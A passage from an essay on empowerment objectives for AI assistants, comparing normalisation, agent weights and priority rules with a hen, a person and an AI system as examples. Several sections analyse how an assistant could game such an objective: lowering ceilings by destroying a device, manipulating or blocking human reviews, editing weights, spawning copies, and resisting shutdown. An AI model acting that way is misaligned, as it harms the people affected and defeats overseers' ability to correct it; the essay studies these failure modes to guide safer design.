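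Dividing by the full theoretical limit, n·log₂|A|, also removes the effect of speed. Every agent in the running example except the caged hen then scores 1 both before and after any upgrade. On the endless grid, five steps give 5.93/11.61 = 0.51 (own calculation). The ratio measures how fully an agent's surroundings let it use its actions, which could help in comparing two enclosures for the same hen, but it doesn't reflect the benefit of having more actions or acting faster. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid any such division so that they can compare empowerment with the information needed to identify a person's goal.

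### Equal swings over the options at hand

Another family of methods looks only at the decision the assistant faces. Range normalisation sets each agent's score to 0 under the option that is worst for it and to 1 under the option that is best:

(E − lowest E) / (highest E − lowest E)

When the assistant's options are the three interventions, the hen scores 1 if the assistant releases her and 0 otherwise. The person scores 1 only with the device, and the AI system scores 1 only with the compute. Every option totals 1, so they tie. Variance normalisation, which divides each agent's scores by their standard deviation, also produces a tie, because each agent gains 2.12 standard deviations from its one good option over its two equally bad ones (own calculations).

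The tie does not reflect how much each agent gains. It would hold whether the compute added a thousand bits or a thousandth of a bit, because each agent's best and worst options define its scale.

Options that nobody would choose also change the scale. Suppose the assistant could also take away the person's switch, leaving them with 0 bits. The person's range would then be 0 to 20 bits, and the device would cover only three quarters of it. Releasing the hen and adding the compute would each total 1.25, while the device would total 1 (own calculations), so adding an option to harm the person would make helping them a lower priority.

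Variance normalisation is sensitive even to duplicate options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post about normalising utility functions, lists ["cloning indifference"](#) among the properties to test for.

If the assistant could release the hen through any of three doors, her gain would fall to 2.04 standard deviations, while the person and the AI system would each gain 2.50 from their own options (own calculation). The extra doors would make her gain the smallest, so the method fails the test in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*.

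With only two options, range normalisation amounts to a vote. Each agent that isn't indifferent scores 1 for the option that gives it more empowerment and 0 for the other, however large or small the difference in bits. Votes between pairs of options can form a cycle in which every option loses to another, as with these three plans (own example).

| Plan | Hen | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
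| A | 10 bits | 5 bits | 220 bits |
| B | 5 bits | 20 bits | 200 bits |
| C | 0 bits | 10 bits | 240 bits |

The hen and the AI system do better under A than B, the hen and the person do better under B than C, and the person and the AI system do better under C than A. An assistant offered the plans in pairs would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

### The case for equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every method of this kind can produce such cycles if it rescales separately for each decision. They call these methods narrow and prefer broad ones, which use a single scale for all the decisions one might face, with each decision weighted by how likely it was at the outset. A ceiling that stays the same across decisions works much like a broad range normalisation with a minimum of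 zero.

Broad methods also let some decisions matter more than others, so releasing a hen can count for more than moving her perch. They are harder to use because they require knowing how the available options compare with all the others that might have come up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard of what is right, not a procedure to follow. The difficulty is more serious for an AI because its objective has to serve as a procedure.

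Their main subject is moral uncertainty, where someone gives some credence to several moral theories and has to combine their verdicts. They want theories with equal credence to have equal influence, which they call the principle of equal say, and they apply the same reasoning to people's utilities. They argue that range normalisation fails this standard. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism with limits on how good or bad things can be, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Giving both theories the same range makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first. Sophie then mustn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

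They tentatively favour variance normalisation, and one of their arguments is geometric. An agent's scores under the different options can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. An agent with the same score under every option has no influence on the choice, so any agent's influence can be measured by the distance from its point to the nearest point with equal scores. In the running example, the distances are 8.2 for the hen, 12.2 for the person and 32.7 for the AI system (own calculations). For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's scores, so agents with equal variances have equal influence. The result depends on using straight-line distance. Another standard measure, which uses only the largest difference between coordinates, leads to range normalisation instead.

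Their other argument is based on voting power. If a slight increase in a theory's credence should improve the expected outcome, as judged by that theory, by the same amount for every theory, then variance normalisation is the only method that meets this requirement.

For empowerment, however, variance normalisation can favour an agent whose position is secure. Suppose the hen is equally likely to have 0 or 10 bits, and the AI system has 200 bits in 98% of situations, 240 in 1% and 0 in 1%. The standard deviations are 5 and 20.3 bits, so releasing the hen, a gain of 10 bits, counts for 2.0, and adding the compute, a gain of 40 bits, counts for 1.97. If protecting the system from shutdown cuts its chance of having 0 bits to 0.1% and raises its chance of having 200 bits to 98.9%, its standard deviation falls to 7.5 bits and adding the compute counts for 5.3, nearly three times as much as before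 (own calculations).

Economists have studied range normalisation for people's preferences under the name relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adds the results. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms, a set of conditions for combining individual preferences that no rule can satisfy in full. One of Arrow's conditions is that society's ranking of two options should not depend on any others. Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the part of this condition that stops the ranking from responding to how strongly people feel. When strength of feeling is measured by comparing an option with other options, those other options affect the ranking, as the threat to the person's switch did.

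Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the same rule from the economist John Harsanyi's axioms for utilitarianism and an added condition of impartiality. The condition applies when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and nobody else is affected. These results are a serious argument for giving people equal ranges when only their preferences are known. They don't apply directly to empowerment, because an agent may not prefer the option that gives it the most bits.

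### What equal ranges take for granted

Unlike utilities, empowerment values already share a unit, because they are measured in bits. Normalising them replaces a comparison of influence with a comparison of something else, so the designer needs a reason to think the new comparison is the right one.

Sen doubted that the 0-to-1 scale is particularly fair. In a 1970 passage that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, he points out that one could just as symmetrically give the worst option 0 and make all the options' values add up to 1. The choice can matter, for example if the assistant could also offer the person a cheaper device with four actions, which gives 10 bits. The table shows how much each original intervention would then add for the agent it helps (own calculations).

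| Rule | Releasing the hen | Better device | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal variances | 2.31 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Values add up to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The device ties under the first rule, wins under the second and loses under the third. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's alternative because it weights two mirror-image theories differently. This test narrows the choice, but equal ranges and equal variances both pass it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three philosophers, describes the search for a principled way to normalise as a failure in a certain sense.

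Hausman (1995) gives a stronger defence of equal ranges, one that doesn't appeal to fairness, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Hausman argues that if wellbeing is just the satisfaction of preferences, two people who are each at the top of their own scale must be equally well off, because neither has anything left to satisfy. The same holds at the bottom. But Hausman thinks the resulting comparisons are so implausible that they count against identifying wellbeing with preference satisfaction. Weintraub argues in a critical note on the paper that Hausman has not shown that matching the ends of people's scales is the only way to compare their preferences.

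Even if Hausman is right, his argument gives little support to the methods above. It uses a person's whole scale, from the worst to the best they have conceived of, rather than the best and worst options in one decision. It also requires the scale to have a top and a bottom, and the scale of an AI system whose owners can always add hardware may have no top. A hen with her full 10 bits has not necessarily satisfied all her preferences, so the argument doesn't show that she is as well off as a person with 20 bits.

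In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hausman's article, one reader objected that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst to its best state as good as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. Dividing each agent's empowerment by its ceiling raises the same problem. A program that can control only one bit scores 1 once it controls that bit, and a thousand copies could score 1,000 if each received a full share. A designer who divides by a ceiling therefore assumes that reaching it is equally important for every agent, which is much of what the designer set out to decide.

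Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several purposes that normalisation could serve, of which fairness between agents fits empowerment best. A designer can accept that the AI system has more influence than the hen and still refuse to let the system dominate the decision. Normalisation for this purpose applies only to agents that can be treated unfairly, so the designer has to decide whether the AI system is one of them.

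### Raising the ratio by lowering the ceiling

An assistant can raise E/C by increasing E or by reducing the ceiling C. If it re-estimates ceilings as it goes along, reducing C may be easier.

Suppose the assistant defines the person's ceiling as the most empowerment they could still reach from where they are now. While the device is available, the ceiling is 20 bits and the person scores 5/20 = 0.25. The assistant can either try to fit the device, with a 90% chance of success, or destroy the only one. Trying gives an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. Destroying it lowers the ceiling to 5 bits, so the person is certain to score 5/5 = 1 (own calculations). An assistant that maximised the ratio would therefore destroy the device.

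The AI could get the same result without touching the device. If it estimated the ceiling from the person's record over the past year, it could wait until the record contained only the switch. It might also persuade a doctor that the person was unsuited to the device. Breeding could lower the norm for animals. If breeders produced hens that could use only two of the four actions, a norm based on the new breed would be 5 bits, and the hens would score 1.

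Individual power has a similar weakness when divided by its ceiling, which is log₂N for N separate goals. A person who can attain 32 of 1,024 goals scores 5/10 = 0.5, and deleting the 992 goals they can't attain raises this to 5/5 = 1 (own calculation). The undivided measure gives no incentive to delete unreachable goals, because they don't affect it. Heitzig and Potham worry that "convenient" but inaccurate world models and sets of goals could lead to wishful thinking, and they note that an AI following their objective would influence its own effective reward.

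The agents being scored may also have an incentive to mislead the assistant. If the AI system could reach 1,000 bits but its developer reported 240, the gain from the compute would rise from 0.04 to 0.17 (own calculation). A better normalisation formula can't easily prevent this kind of misreporting. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no normalisation is immune to lying if it avoids outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative and doesn't let one party dictate the result.

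### Fixing ceilings in advance

The simplest precaution is to set every ceiling before the assistant starts work and give it no means of changing them. The designer should record each ceiling with its date, the evidence for it and the modelling choices behind it. The scores have to use the same model as the ceilings. If a later study raised the released hen's estimated empowerment to 30 bits while her ceiling stayed at 10, her scaled score would be 3, although the maximum should be 1.

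People with a stake in the result shouldn't set the figures alone. Nussbaum (2018) warns in *The Moral Status of Animals* that our interest in the comforts we get from using animals easily corrupts our sympathy for them, and thinks theories of justice can help correct self-serving distortions. An egg producer who judged hens by what they do in cages would give them a ceiling close to zero. A developer selling upgrades would have a reason to set its AI system's ceiling as low as possible.

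Fixed ceilings go out of date as agents' capacities grow. Suppose a new implant could give the person 30 bits. If scores are capped at 1, the assistant has no reason to offer it to someone who already has 20. Without a cap, the person would score 1.5, but an AI system whose hardware grew to 2,400 bits would score 10, as much as ten unimpaired people (own calculations). A designer could cap only the AI system, but that would mean judging whose further gains matter.

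Scheduled reviews by people would keep the ceilings more accurate. But an assistant that expected a review could try to influence it, for example by hiding evidence that a person could do more. The designer can remove that incentive by making the assistant evaluate all future outcomes, including those after the next review, with today's ceilings. If the person's ceiling is 20 bits today, destroying the device leaves them with a score of 5/20 = 0.25, whatever the reviewers later decide.

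An assistant that plans far ahead may then have a reason to prevent the review, because new ceilings would lead it to act in ways that score worse under the current ones. The designer would therefore also have to keep the review out of the assistant's control, and accept that between reviews the assistant will act on some ceilings that people already know are wrong.

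## Deciding which agents count and with what weight

A designer must decide which agents count before rescaling or adding their scores. The empowerment formula doesn't determine this, because it applies to anything that has outputs and can register their effects. Suppose a thermostat can switch a heater on or off at each of five steps, and each of the 32 possible patterns gives it a different final temperature reading. The thermostat then has 5 bits of empowerment, the same as the person with the single switch (own calculation).

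Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* discusses which values to build into a future superintelligence. Moret accepts Baum's argument that designers can't leave three matters for the AI to work out: whose views or interests it includes (standing), how it identifies them (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). In an empowerment objective, measurement covers the choice of actions, sensors and horizon, and aggregation covers the sum. The designer settles standing by listing the agents to include, and may also give each one a weight.

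### Four candidate sets

The table shows which intervention in the running example adds the most to a plain sum over each set of agents (own calculations).

| Agents included | Best intervention | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Better device for the person | 15 bits |
| Sentient beings, if the AI system is not sentient | Better device for the person | 15 bits |
| Sentient beings, if the AI system is sentient | More compute for the AI system | 40 bits |
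| All agents | More compute for the AI system | 40 bits |
| All agents except the assistant | More compute for the AI system | 40 bits |

The assistant never releases the hen. Putting her on the list only lets her compete, and her 10 bits lose to the person's 15.

Heitzig and Potham include only humans. Their main worry is that people will lose power, and counting only humans rules out trading a person's power for a machine's. Everyone counts equally, because the aggregate depends on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. The main objection is that animals then matter only as things that people can affect. Suppose a keeper can open a hen's cage or leave it shut, which gives the keeper 1 bit of power. Opening the cage for good would remove that bit, so an assistant would have a slight reason to leave the hen inside until the keeper decided (own example).

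Moret raises a similar objection to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. Moret imagines versions that consult only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Those people might decide on reflection to treat everyone else's interests as equal to their own, but few of us would accept the risk that they wouldn't. Moret argues that animals and possible digital minds face the same risk from a version that consults only humans, and that factory farming makes the risk look larger. Moret presents this as a strong reason to include them, though one that other considerations could outweigh in practice.

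An assistant that maximises people's options doesn't take their wishes into account, including any concern they have for animals. A keeper who wants a hen freed has the same empowerment score as one who has never thought about it. One defence of human-only proposals therefore works poorly for empowerment, namely that an AI that serves people will care about animals because people do. Moret attributes a version of this defence to Stuart Russell.

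Including all sentient beings, meaning those that can experience and feel, would include the hen for her own sake. The strongest reason for this criterion is that a being without experiences doesn't seem to care what happens to it. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020), a review essay, defends this view against the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks agency is what matters. Kagan imagines a being that experiences the colour blue and nothing else, with no pleasure, pain or preferences, and doubts that it counts morally. Brouwer and van der Deijl answer that such a being may count, but nothing can make it better or worse off. Including it would therefore make no difference under an objective that measures welfare. Under an empowerment objective, the assistant could devote substantial resources to any influence the being had.

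The larger difficulty is finding out which agents are sentient. Two systems with the same actions, sensors and outcomes have the same empowerment even if only one of them feels anything, so the designer needs evidence of sentience from outside the empowerment calculation.

A designer could avoid that question by including all agents. The best reason to do so, given by Pumo, is that more choice helps an agent get almost anything it could want, whether or not it is sentient. Kagan's view also lends some support. He defines agency as having preferences and desires and acting on them, and thinks that a robot like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could count morally without being sentient.

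Brouwer and van der Deijl object that if a desire is only a disposition to act in ways that bring about some state of affairs, then a thermostat has desires, and so does moss that grows away from the sun. Kagan told them that one could require an agent to represent the world and respond to it in a more complex way. They doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity. Such a line would also bring back some capacity bias, because the simplest agents would fall below it and get no weight (own inference).

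Including every agent also means including those with terrible aims. Pumo assigns negative moral value to such aims, for example an AI's wish to turn the universe into paperclips, because they do more damage the more agency the agents holding them have. A plain sum counts this damage only if it lowers other agents' scores within the horizon. Giving the paperclip maximiser a negative weight would require the designer to judge its goals, but empowerment is designed to ignore goals.

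The remaining option is to include all agents except the AI doing the optimising. An assistant that counts its own bits can raise the total by upgrading itself, and leaving it out removes that incentive. If the compute in the running example were for the assistant itself, those 40 bits would not count and the assistant would buy the device. But the assistant could get round this by using its resources to start a separate system that does count. The designer would have to exclude copies, successors and anything else the assistant controls, and other companies' AI systems would still count.

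Excluding the assistant from the sum doesn't stop it from gaining power. Heitzig and Potham, whose aggregate leaves out the robot, note that a robot doing research for people might gain more power than the people do, because only the robot can understand some of its findings. They consider it debatable whether that is a problem if people's power also grows.

### How large a weight has to be

A designer who includes the AI system can still count it for less by multiplying its score by an agent weight w. With a weight of 1 for the person, the compute adds 40w and the device adds 15, so the assistant prefers the device when

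w < 15/40 = 0.375

The hen's release ranks above the compute if her weight is 1 and the AI system's is below 0.25. She would need a weight above 1.5 for her release to rank above the device (own calculations).

A weight that is low enough for one decision may be too high for another. At 0.375, the AI system's 200 bits count as 75, so an assistant that had to choose would save the system rather than three unimpaired people. The weight would have to be below 0.1 for the system to count less than one unimpaired person, and below 0.025 for it to count less than the person with the single switch. A fixed weight can also become too high as hardware improves. If both the system and its upgrade were ten times as fast, the compute would add 400 bits, and the threshold for preferring the device would drop from 0.375 to 0.0375 (own calculations).

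A designer can use these thresholds to work out the effect of a given weight, but needs some other basis for choosing the weight. The table shows what three ways of choosing weights imply for different agents.

| Basis for the weight | Hen | Person with a severe cognitive impairment | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral status | Well below 1 | At or below 1, but above animals with similar capacities | Depends on its mental capacities, and could exceed 1 |
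| Equal consideration of interests | Full weight for each interest | Full weight for each interest | Full weight for any interests it has, otherwise zero |
| Probability of sentience | The probability that hens are sentient | 1, if there is no doubt that the person is sentient | The probability that the system is sentient |

### Moral status

Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* is an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), which argues that animals count morally, but for less than people do. He reasons that the psychological capacities that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and that without some special reason to think otherwise, we should expect a being with more of them to count for more. Kagan stresses that this view does not excuse how people treat animals now, which he calls a moral horror.

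He expects a workable theory to have about half a dozen levels of status. His sketch, offered only as an illustration, has people at the top, followed by animals such as dolphins and great apes, then dogs, pigs and parrots, then rabbits and cows, then most birds, fish and reptiles, and finally insects and spiders. But when he describes what most people think, he groups chickens with rabbits, above fish. He doesn't attach numbers to the levels. If their weights were evenly spaced from 1/6 to 1, releasing the hen would count as 3.3 bits at the level of most birds and 5 bits at the level of rabbits (own calculation).

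The person with the single switch has a physical impairment, so their status is the same as anyone else's. A severe cognitive impairment is different, because it affects the capacities on which Kagan bases status. He reduces the effect by appealing to "modal personhood", the fact that the impaired human could have been a person in the full sense. In Elmore's summary, such humans count for less than typical adults but more than animals with the same capacities. But people are poor at identifying who falls just short of being a person, so Kagan allows that the best rules might give full status even to significantly impaired humans, with exceptions only for the most extreme cases.

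Kagan's theory matters for AI systems mainly because it allows for "superior beings" whose moral status is higher than ours. Kagan finds this possibility humbling but not unacceptable. If an AI system had the required capacities and received a weight of 2, the compute would count as 80 bits instead of 40 (own calculation). Weighting by moral status could therefore increase the capacity bias that a designer wanted to correct.

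Kagan's reason for using only a few levels also applies less well to an AI. He thinks we should judge moral rules by how well real people, with their limited knowledge and motivation, could follow them. With dozens of levels, people would put animals in the wrong ones. He uses the same point to explain why ordinary adults can share one status despite their different mental abilities, since a coarse scheme has only one level for all of them. An AI might be able to track thousands of levels without error. The designer would then need another reason to stop it from giving people slightly different weights, or would have to impose equal weights as a rule (own inference).

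### Equal consideration

Peter Singer holds that similar interests count equally whoever has them, a position Kagan calls unitarianism. Brouwer and van der Deijl quote Singer's claim that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad in humans and animals. On this view, a severe cognitive impairment does not change how much someone's pain matters. An AI system gets the same consideration as anyone else if it can suffer, and none if it has no interests.

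Equal consideration can require different weights per bit. An interest is something that matters to the agent, and the hen's interest in leaving her cage may be much stronger than the 10 bits reflect. If release matters as much to her as the device matters to the person, the two gains should count equally, so each of her bits needs a weight of 1.5 (own calculation). Her weight per bit would then be higher than the person's, although neither has a higher status. To apply Singer's principle, a designer would have to estimate how much each change in influence matters to each agent, which can't be worked out from the bits alone.

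Kagan's central argument against equal consideration is about fairness. As Brouwer and van der Deijl explain it, animals usually have lower welfare than people, so if everyone counts equally, any principle that favours the worse off would require people to spend nearly all their efforts on animals. Kagan thinks this asks too much of people, but Brouwer and van der Deijl think unitarians can resist the argument. The argument may also have less force for an AI assistant, which has no life of its own to give up, although the people whose money and electricity it uses do (own inference).

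### Probability of sentience

A designer who thinks that only sentient beings count, but isn't sure which beings are sentient, can multiply each agent's bits by the probability that the agent is sentient. Suppose the designer is certain about the person, 90% confident about the hen and 10% confident about the AI system. The person's device then adds 15 expected bits, releasing the hen adds 9, and the AI system's compute upgrade adds 4 (own calculations from assumed probabilities). The upgrade would rank first only if the AI system's probability of being sentient were above 37.5%.

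A low probability of sentience gives less protection when whole scores are at stake. If the AI system has a 10% chance of being sentient, its 200 bits have an expected value of 20, the same as an unimpaired person's score. A system with 2,000 bits would match that score at 1%. A designer's doubts about machine sentience can therefore stay the same and still lose their effect as hardware grows.

Multiplying by a probability also ignores correlation between agents. If a thousand identical AI systems each have a 1% chance of being sentient, most likely either all of them are or none is. The expected sum is the same as for ten systems that are certainly sentient. The assistant could therefore devote a lot of resources to machines despite a 99% chance of benefiting nobody who counts.

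The probability that a being is sentient is separate from how much it matters if it is. A designer could give the hen a 90% chance of being sentient and a moral status of 1/3, for a combined weight of 0.3, though Singer would reject the status factor.

### Whether status counts capacity twice

Agents that can do more already score more bits, so weighting them by capacity could count that capacity twice. In the extreme case, the weight is proportional to the score. If an unimpaired person with 20 bits has a weight of 1, the released hen, with 10 bits, has a weight of 0.5, and the AI system, with 200 bits, has a weight of 10. The hen's weighted score is then 5 and the AI system's is 2,000, which squares the ratio between them from 20:1 to 400:1 (own calculation).

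No one in this debate proposes such a weight, and Kagan's levels have a milder effect. With a status of 1/3 for the hen and 1 for the AI system, the ratio would be 60 to 1. But the same worry arises for welfare. Brouwer and van der Deijl note that equal consideration already favours beings with more at stake. A unitarian would save a drowning person over a drowning mouse, because a person's life generally contains more and better goods, such as deeper relationships and more valuable knowledge. Kagan's weights then favour the person a second time.

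Kagan defends weighting by status with a case in which a person and an animal both need help and have the same amount of wellbeing to lose. Kagan is still inclined to think it better to help the person, which suggests that status matters in addition to wellbeing. Anyone who doesn't share that judgement has no reason to weight by status.

A designer could run the same test on bits. Suppose the hen and the person could each gain exactly 10 bits. If the person's gain seems more important because a person can understand the options and plan around them, the weight reflects something the bits don't measure. If it seems more important only because people can usually do more things, the number of bits already reflects that, and the weight counts it twice (own example).

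An upgrade can raise an agent's score without changing its weight. The better device quadruples the person's bits but leaves their mental capacities as they were, so their status stays at 1. Conversely, a person with a severe cognitive impairment and an able body could have many available actions and a lower status. Bits and status are harder to separate in an AI system, because extra compute may let it plan further ahead as well as act faster. The risk of counting capacity twice is therefore greatest for the agents that already have the most bits.

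If the designer has already divided each agent's score by that agent's ceiling, a status weight reintroduces capacity into the sum only once. With a status weight of 1/3, releasing the hen counts as 0.33 instead of 1, so the device, at 0.75, becomes the best choice (own calculation).

### When one agent becomes several

The AI system takes 20 steps in the window, each worth 10 bits, for a total of 200 bits. Its owner could divide the same processing time among ten copies, each taking two steps and having 20 bits. If the copies didn't interact, their plain sum would still be 200 bits, so the plain sum gives no reason to divide an agent in this way (own calculation).

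Giving each agent an equal share does create a reason to divide a digital system into copies. If each of ten copies has a ceiling of 20 bits, which is what its portion of the hardware allows, each scores 1 and together they score 10. The undivided system scored 200/240 = 0.83, so dividing it would add 9.17 to the total. That is more than releasing nine caged hens would add, although the machine can do no more than before. Twenty copies taking one step each would score 20 (own calculations). Hens and people can't divide themselves, so normalisation removes the advantage that digital agents get from speed but gives them one from numbers.

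Keeping the original ceiling of 240 bits for every copy would prevent this, since each copy would score 20/240 and the total would stay at 0.83. But a developer could describe the copies as new products with their own ceilings, so the designer needs a rule for deciding when two programs count as one agent.

One possible rule is to weight by lineage, so that all copies of an original share a single weight and ten copies would get a tenth each. This works well for copies that remain identical, but Pumo points out that copies can diverge and become different individuals. Two systems that began as the same model and have worked for years with different people may have little in common. A lineage rule also lets anyone weaken a rival's system by copying it, because each new copy reduces the weight of the others. Applied to animals, the rule would give a whole flock bred from one pair the weight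 of a single hen (own example).

A designer could instead give each owner one share to divide among all the systems they own. Making more copies would then gain the owner nothing, although setting up more companies might. The rule fits AI systems that are only tools, but the people who use them are already counted, so owners would count twice. If the systems have interests of their own, the weight given to each system's interests would depend on how many other systems its owner has. Under the same rule, each hen on a farm of 10,000 would get a ten-thousandth of a share.

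Pumo's view that an easily copied agent has a weaker claim to be saved may not require a special weight in the sum. If someone can restart the AI system from a backup after one step, shutting it down removes 10 bits of empowerment rather than 200 (own calculation), and a model that includes the backup will give the right figure. Pumo also distinguishes a static backup from a copy that is running and changing, and the loss of the running copy may be permanent. The view covers only which agents to save, not how to divide upgrades among ten running copies.

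Another approach is to give all AI systems together a fixed total weight, however many there are. People could then no longer lose influence to a growing number of machines. The drawback is that any AI system that did matter morally would lose weight every time someone started another one.

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate does not reward adding agents. One of their axioms requires that adding an all-powerful human leave the aggregate unchanged. Since the aggregate rises with each person's power, adding anyone less powerful must lower it (own inference). An assistant would therefore have no reason to create copies of agents, but it could raise the aggregate by removing someone from the list of people counted. People who die would have to stay on the list with very little power, because otherwise their deaths would raise the aggregate.

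### A designer's weights in practice

In Salge and Polani's substitute for Asimov's laws, the designer has to weight human empowerment against the robot's own empowerment and its responsiveness to the human. If human empowerment always came first, as the strict order of Asimov's laws suggests, the other two quantities would almost never affect the robot's behaviour, because it can nearly always find some small way to increase human empowerment.

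Salge and Polani illustrate the problem with a choice between scratching one person and allowing the destruction of every peaceful robot on Earth. A strict order forbids the scratch. They think some harms are small enough to accept to save the robots, so they consider a weighted sum. They describe a computer game in which enemies threaten a player and a companion character that follows such a sum. The companion saves itself first, letting the player take minor damage, and then deals with the threat to the player. This breaks the strict order, but the player may be better off with a slight injury and a living companion.

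Salge and Polani doubt that a plain weighted sum has any natural set of weights. They suggest that people build robots to increase their own options, so the robot's empowerment and its responsiveness matter because of what they eventually do for people. They conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would look after itself just by maximising human empowerment, so its own bits would need no separate weight. In the running example, the compute would then count for nothing because the agents don't interact. If it let the AI system raise the person's own empowerment by 16 bits, it would score higher than the device (own calculation).

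This is a good solution for machines that are only tools. But it requires the robot to predict distant effects, and Salge and Polani have not shown that the solution works. It also doesn't help the hen, who exists for her own sake and might be of no use to anyone.

Until robots can plan that far ahead, designers who include robot empowerment have to choose its weight, and capacity bias can make a cautious choice unsafe later. Suppose a robot with 20 bits has a weight of 0.1. It will sacrifice up to 2 bits of a person's empowerment to save itself. After an upgrade to 200 bits, the same weight makes its survival worth 20 bits, as much as an unimpaired person's survival (own calculation). A designer could prevent this by capping the robot's total weighted score or by reducing its weight with every upgrade.

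### Who may change the weights

An assistant that could edit the weights could easily raise its score without giving any agent a new option. For example, changing the AI system's weight from 0.1 to 10 would add 1,980 to the weighted total (own calculation). The precautions for ceilings also work here. The assistant should score the future with today's weights and have no control over the review of those weights.

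The assistant could also change the facts that determine the weights. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that becomes a person after taking a vitamin, and thinks it should then have the same status as other people. If weights followed status, raising a free hen's status from 1/3 to 1 would add 6.7 to the total, twice as much as releasing another hen (own calculation). An assistant might then prefer enhancing a few hens to freeing many. If weights depended on the probability of sentience, the assistant could train AI systems to plead for their lives in order to raise their weights. Brouwer and van der Deijl discuss robots that show deep distress about their offspring without feeling anything, and ask whether someone moved by such a display has been fooled.

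These risks are a reason to leave the weights to people, but people make mistakes too. Kagan expects that most of us would place animals far too low if we had to estimate their capacities case by case, which is one of his reasons for assigning status by species or larger biological groups. An AI that had studied thousands of hours of hens' behaviour might make better estimates. A designer could let it submit that evidence to the reviewers, who would still make the decision. If the AI scores the future with today's weights, changing the hen's weight does not in itself raise its score, although the AI may still slant the evidence to influence what its successors do.

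## Giving priority to the least empowered

With a fixed weight, every bit an agent gains counts the same. If the hen's weight is 1.5, the 10 bits she gains by leaving the cage count the same as another 10 bits gained once she is free. A priority rule ties the weight to the agent's current score, so the less empowered an agent is, the more a gain counts.

### From the priority view to a formula

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first would flourish. The suburb would do more for the first child than the city would for the second, so a utilitarian chooses the suburb. A parent who chooses the city might want the children to be more equal, or might think a benefit matters more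 when it goes to someone badly off.

Parfit separates these two reasons and calls the latter the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The view concerns how badly off someone is in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to altitude, since people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

As a formula, the priority view replaces each score in the plain sum with a function of that score:

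V = Σ f(E), where f always rises but rises more slowly as E grows

Such a function is called concave, and the square root is a simple example. In the running example, releasing the hen adds √10 − √0 = 3.16, the better device adds √20 − √5 = 2.24 and the compute adds √240 − √200 = 1.35 (own calculations), so the assistant releases the hen. Her gain would still be 3.16 if the AI system had 2,000 bits, because each agent's gain is calculated only from that agent's own bits.

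Since f always rises, the assistant also has no reason to reduce the AI system's score when that helps nobody. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say such a loss would be an improvement in one respect. The priority view avoids this problem, which Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection.

Parfit leaves open how much priority the worse off should get, because he thinks we can only judge that case by case. But he insists that the units be equal benefits, so that someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Resources don't meet that condition, because the same amount usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Bits of empowerment probably don't meet it either. A designer who takes the square root of bits could therefore mean that extra bits benefit an agent less and less, or that equal benefits matter less when they go to an agent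 who already has many bits. A designer who believes both needs a more concave function than either belief alone would justify.

Priority also requires a period over which to judge who is worse off. Parfit, like Nagel, distinguishes being worse off over a whole life from being worse off at the moment. Empowerment describes a person's situation at one moment, so an unimpaired person who sleeps through the whole five-step window scores zero. Waking them would add √20 = 4.47, more than releasing the hen would (own calculation). A longer horizon would solve the problem for sleep, but not for a temporary illness that lasts longer than the horizon.

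### Heitzig and Potham's aggregate

Instead of picking a concave function by judgement, Heitzig and Potham derive one from axioms. Their aggregate of the power that people have at a given moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's individual power and ξ (xi) sets the degree of inequality aversion. Each person contributes a term that is 1 at zero bits and shrinks towards nothing as their power grows. The minus sign turns a smaller total into a higher score.

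Several familiar conditions come first. The aggregate must depend only on people's power, treat everyone alike and rise when anyone's power rises. If someone has the same power in two situations, that person's level must not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with the axiom of disempowerment focus, these conditions make the aggregate a sum of some function f of each person's power, up to a final rescaling. Four axioms then determine the shape of f:

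- **Delay invariance.** Discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor must not change the ranking of situations. Such a discount lowers every score by the same number of bits, and only three kinds of curve keep the ranking fixed: a straight line, an exponential that grows ever faster, and one that levels off, −2^(−ξI).
- **Inequality aversion.** Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, must raise the aggregate. This requires a concave curve, so only the one that levels off remains.
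- **Limited trade-off.** Some losses to one person must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. This requires a curve with an upper limit, and leads to the same result.
- **Disempowerment focus.** Adding an all-powerful person must leave the aggregate unchanged, so the curve must level off at exactly zero.

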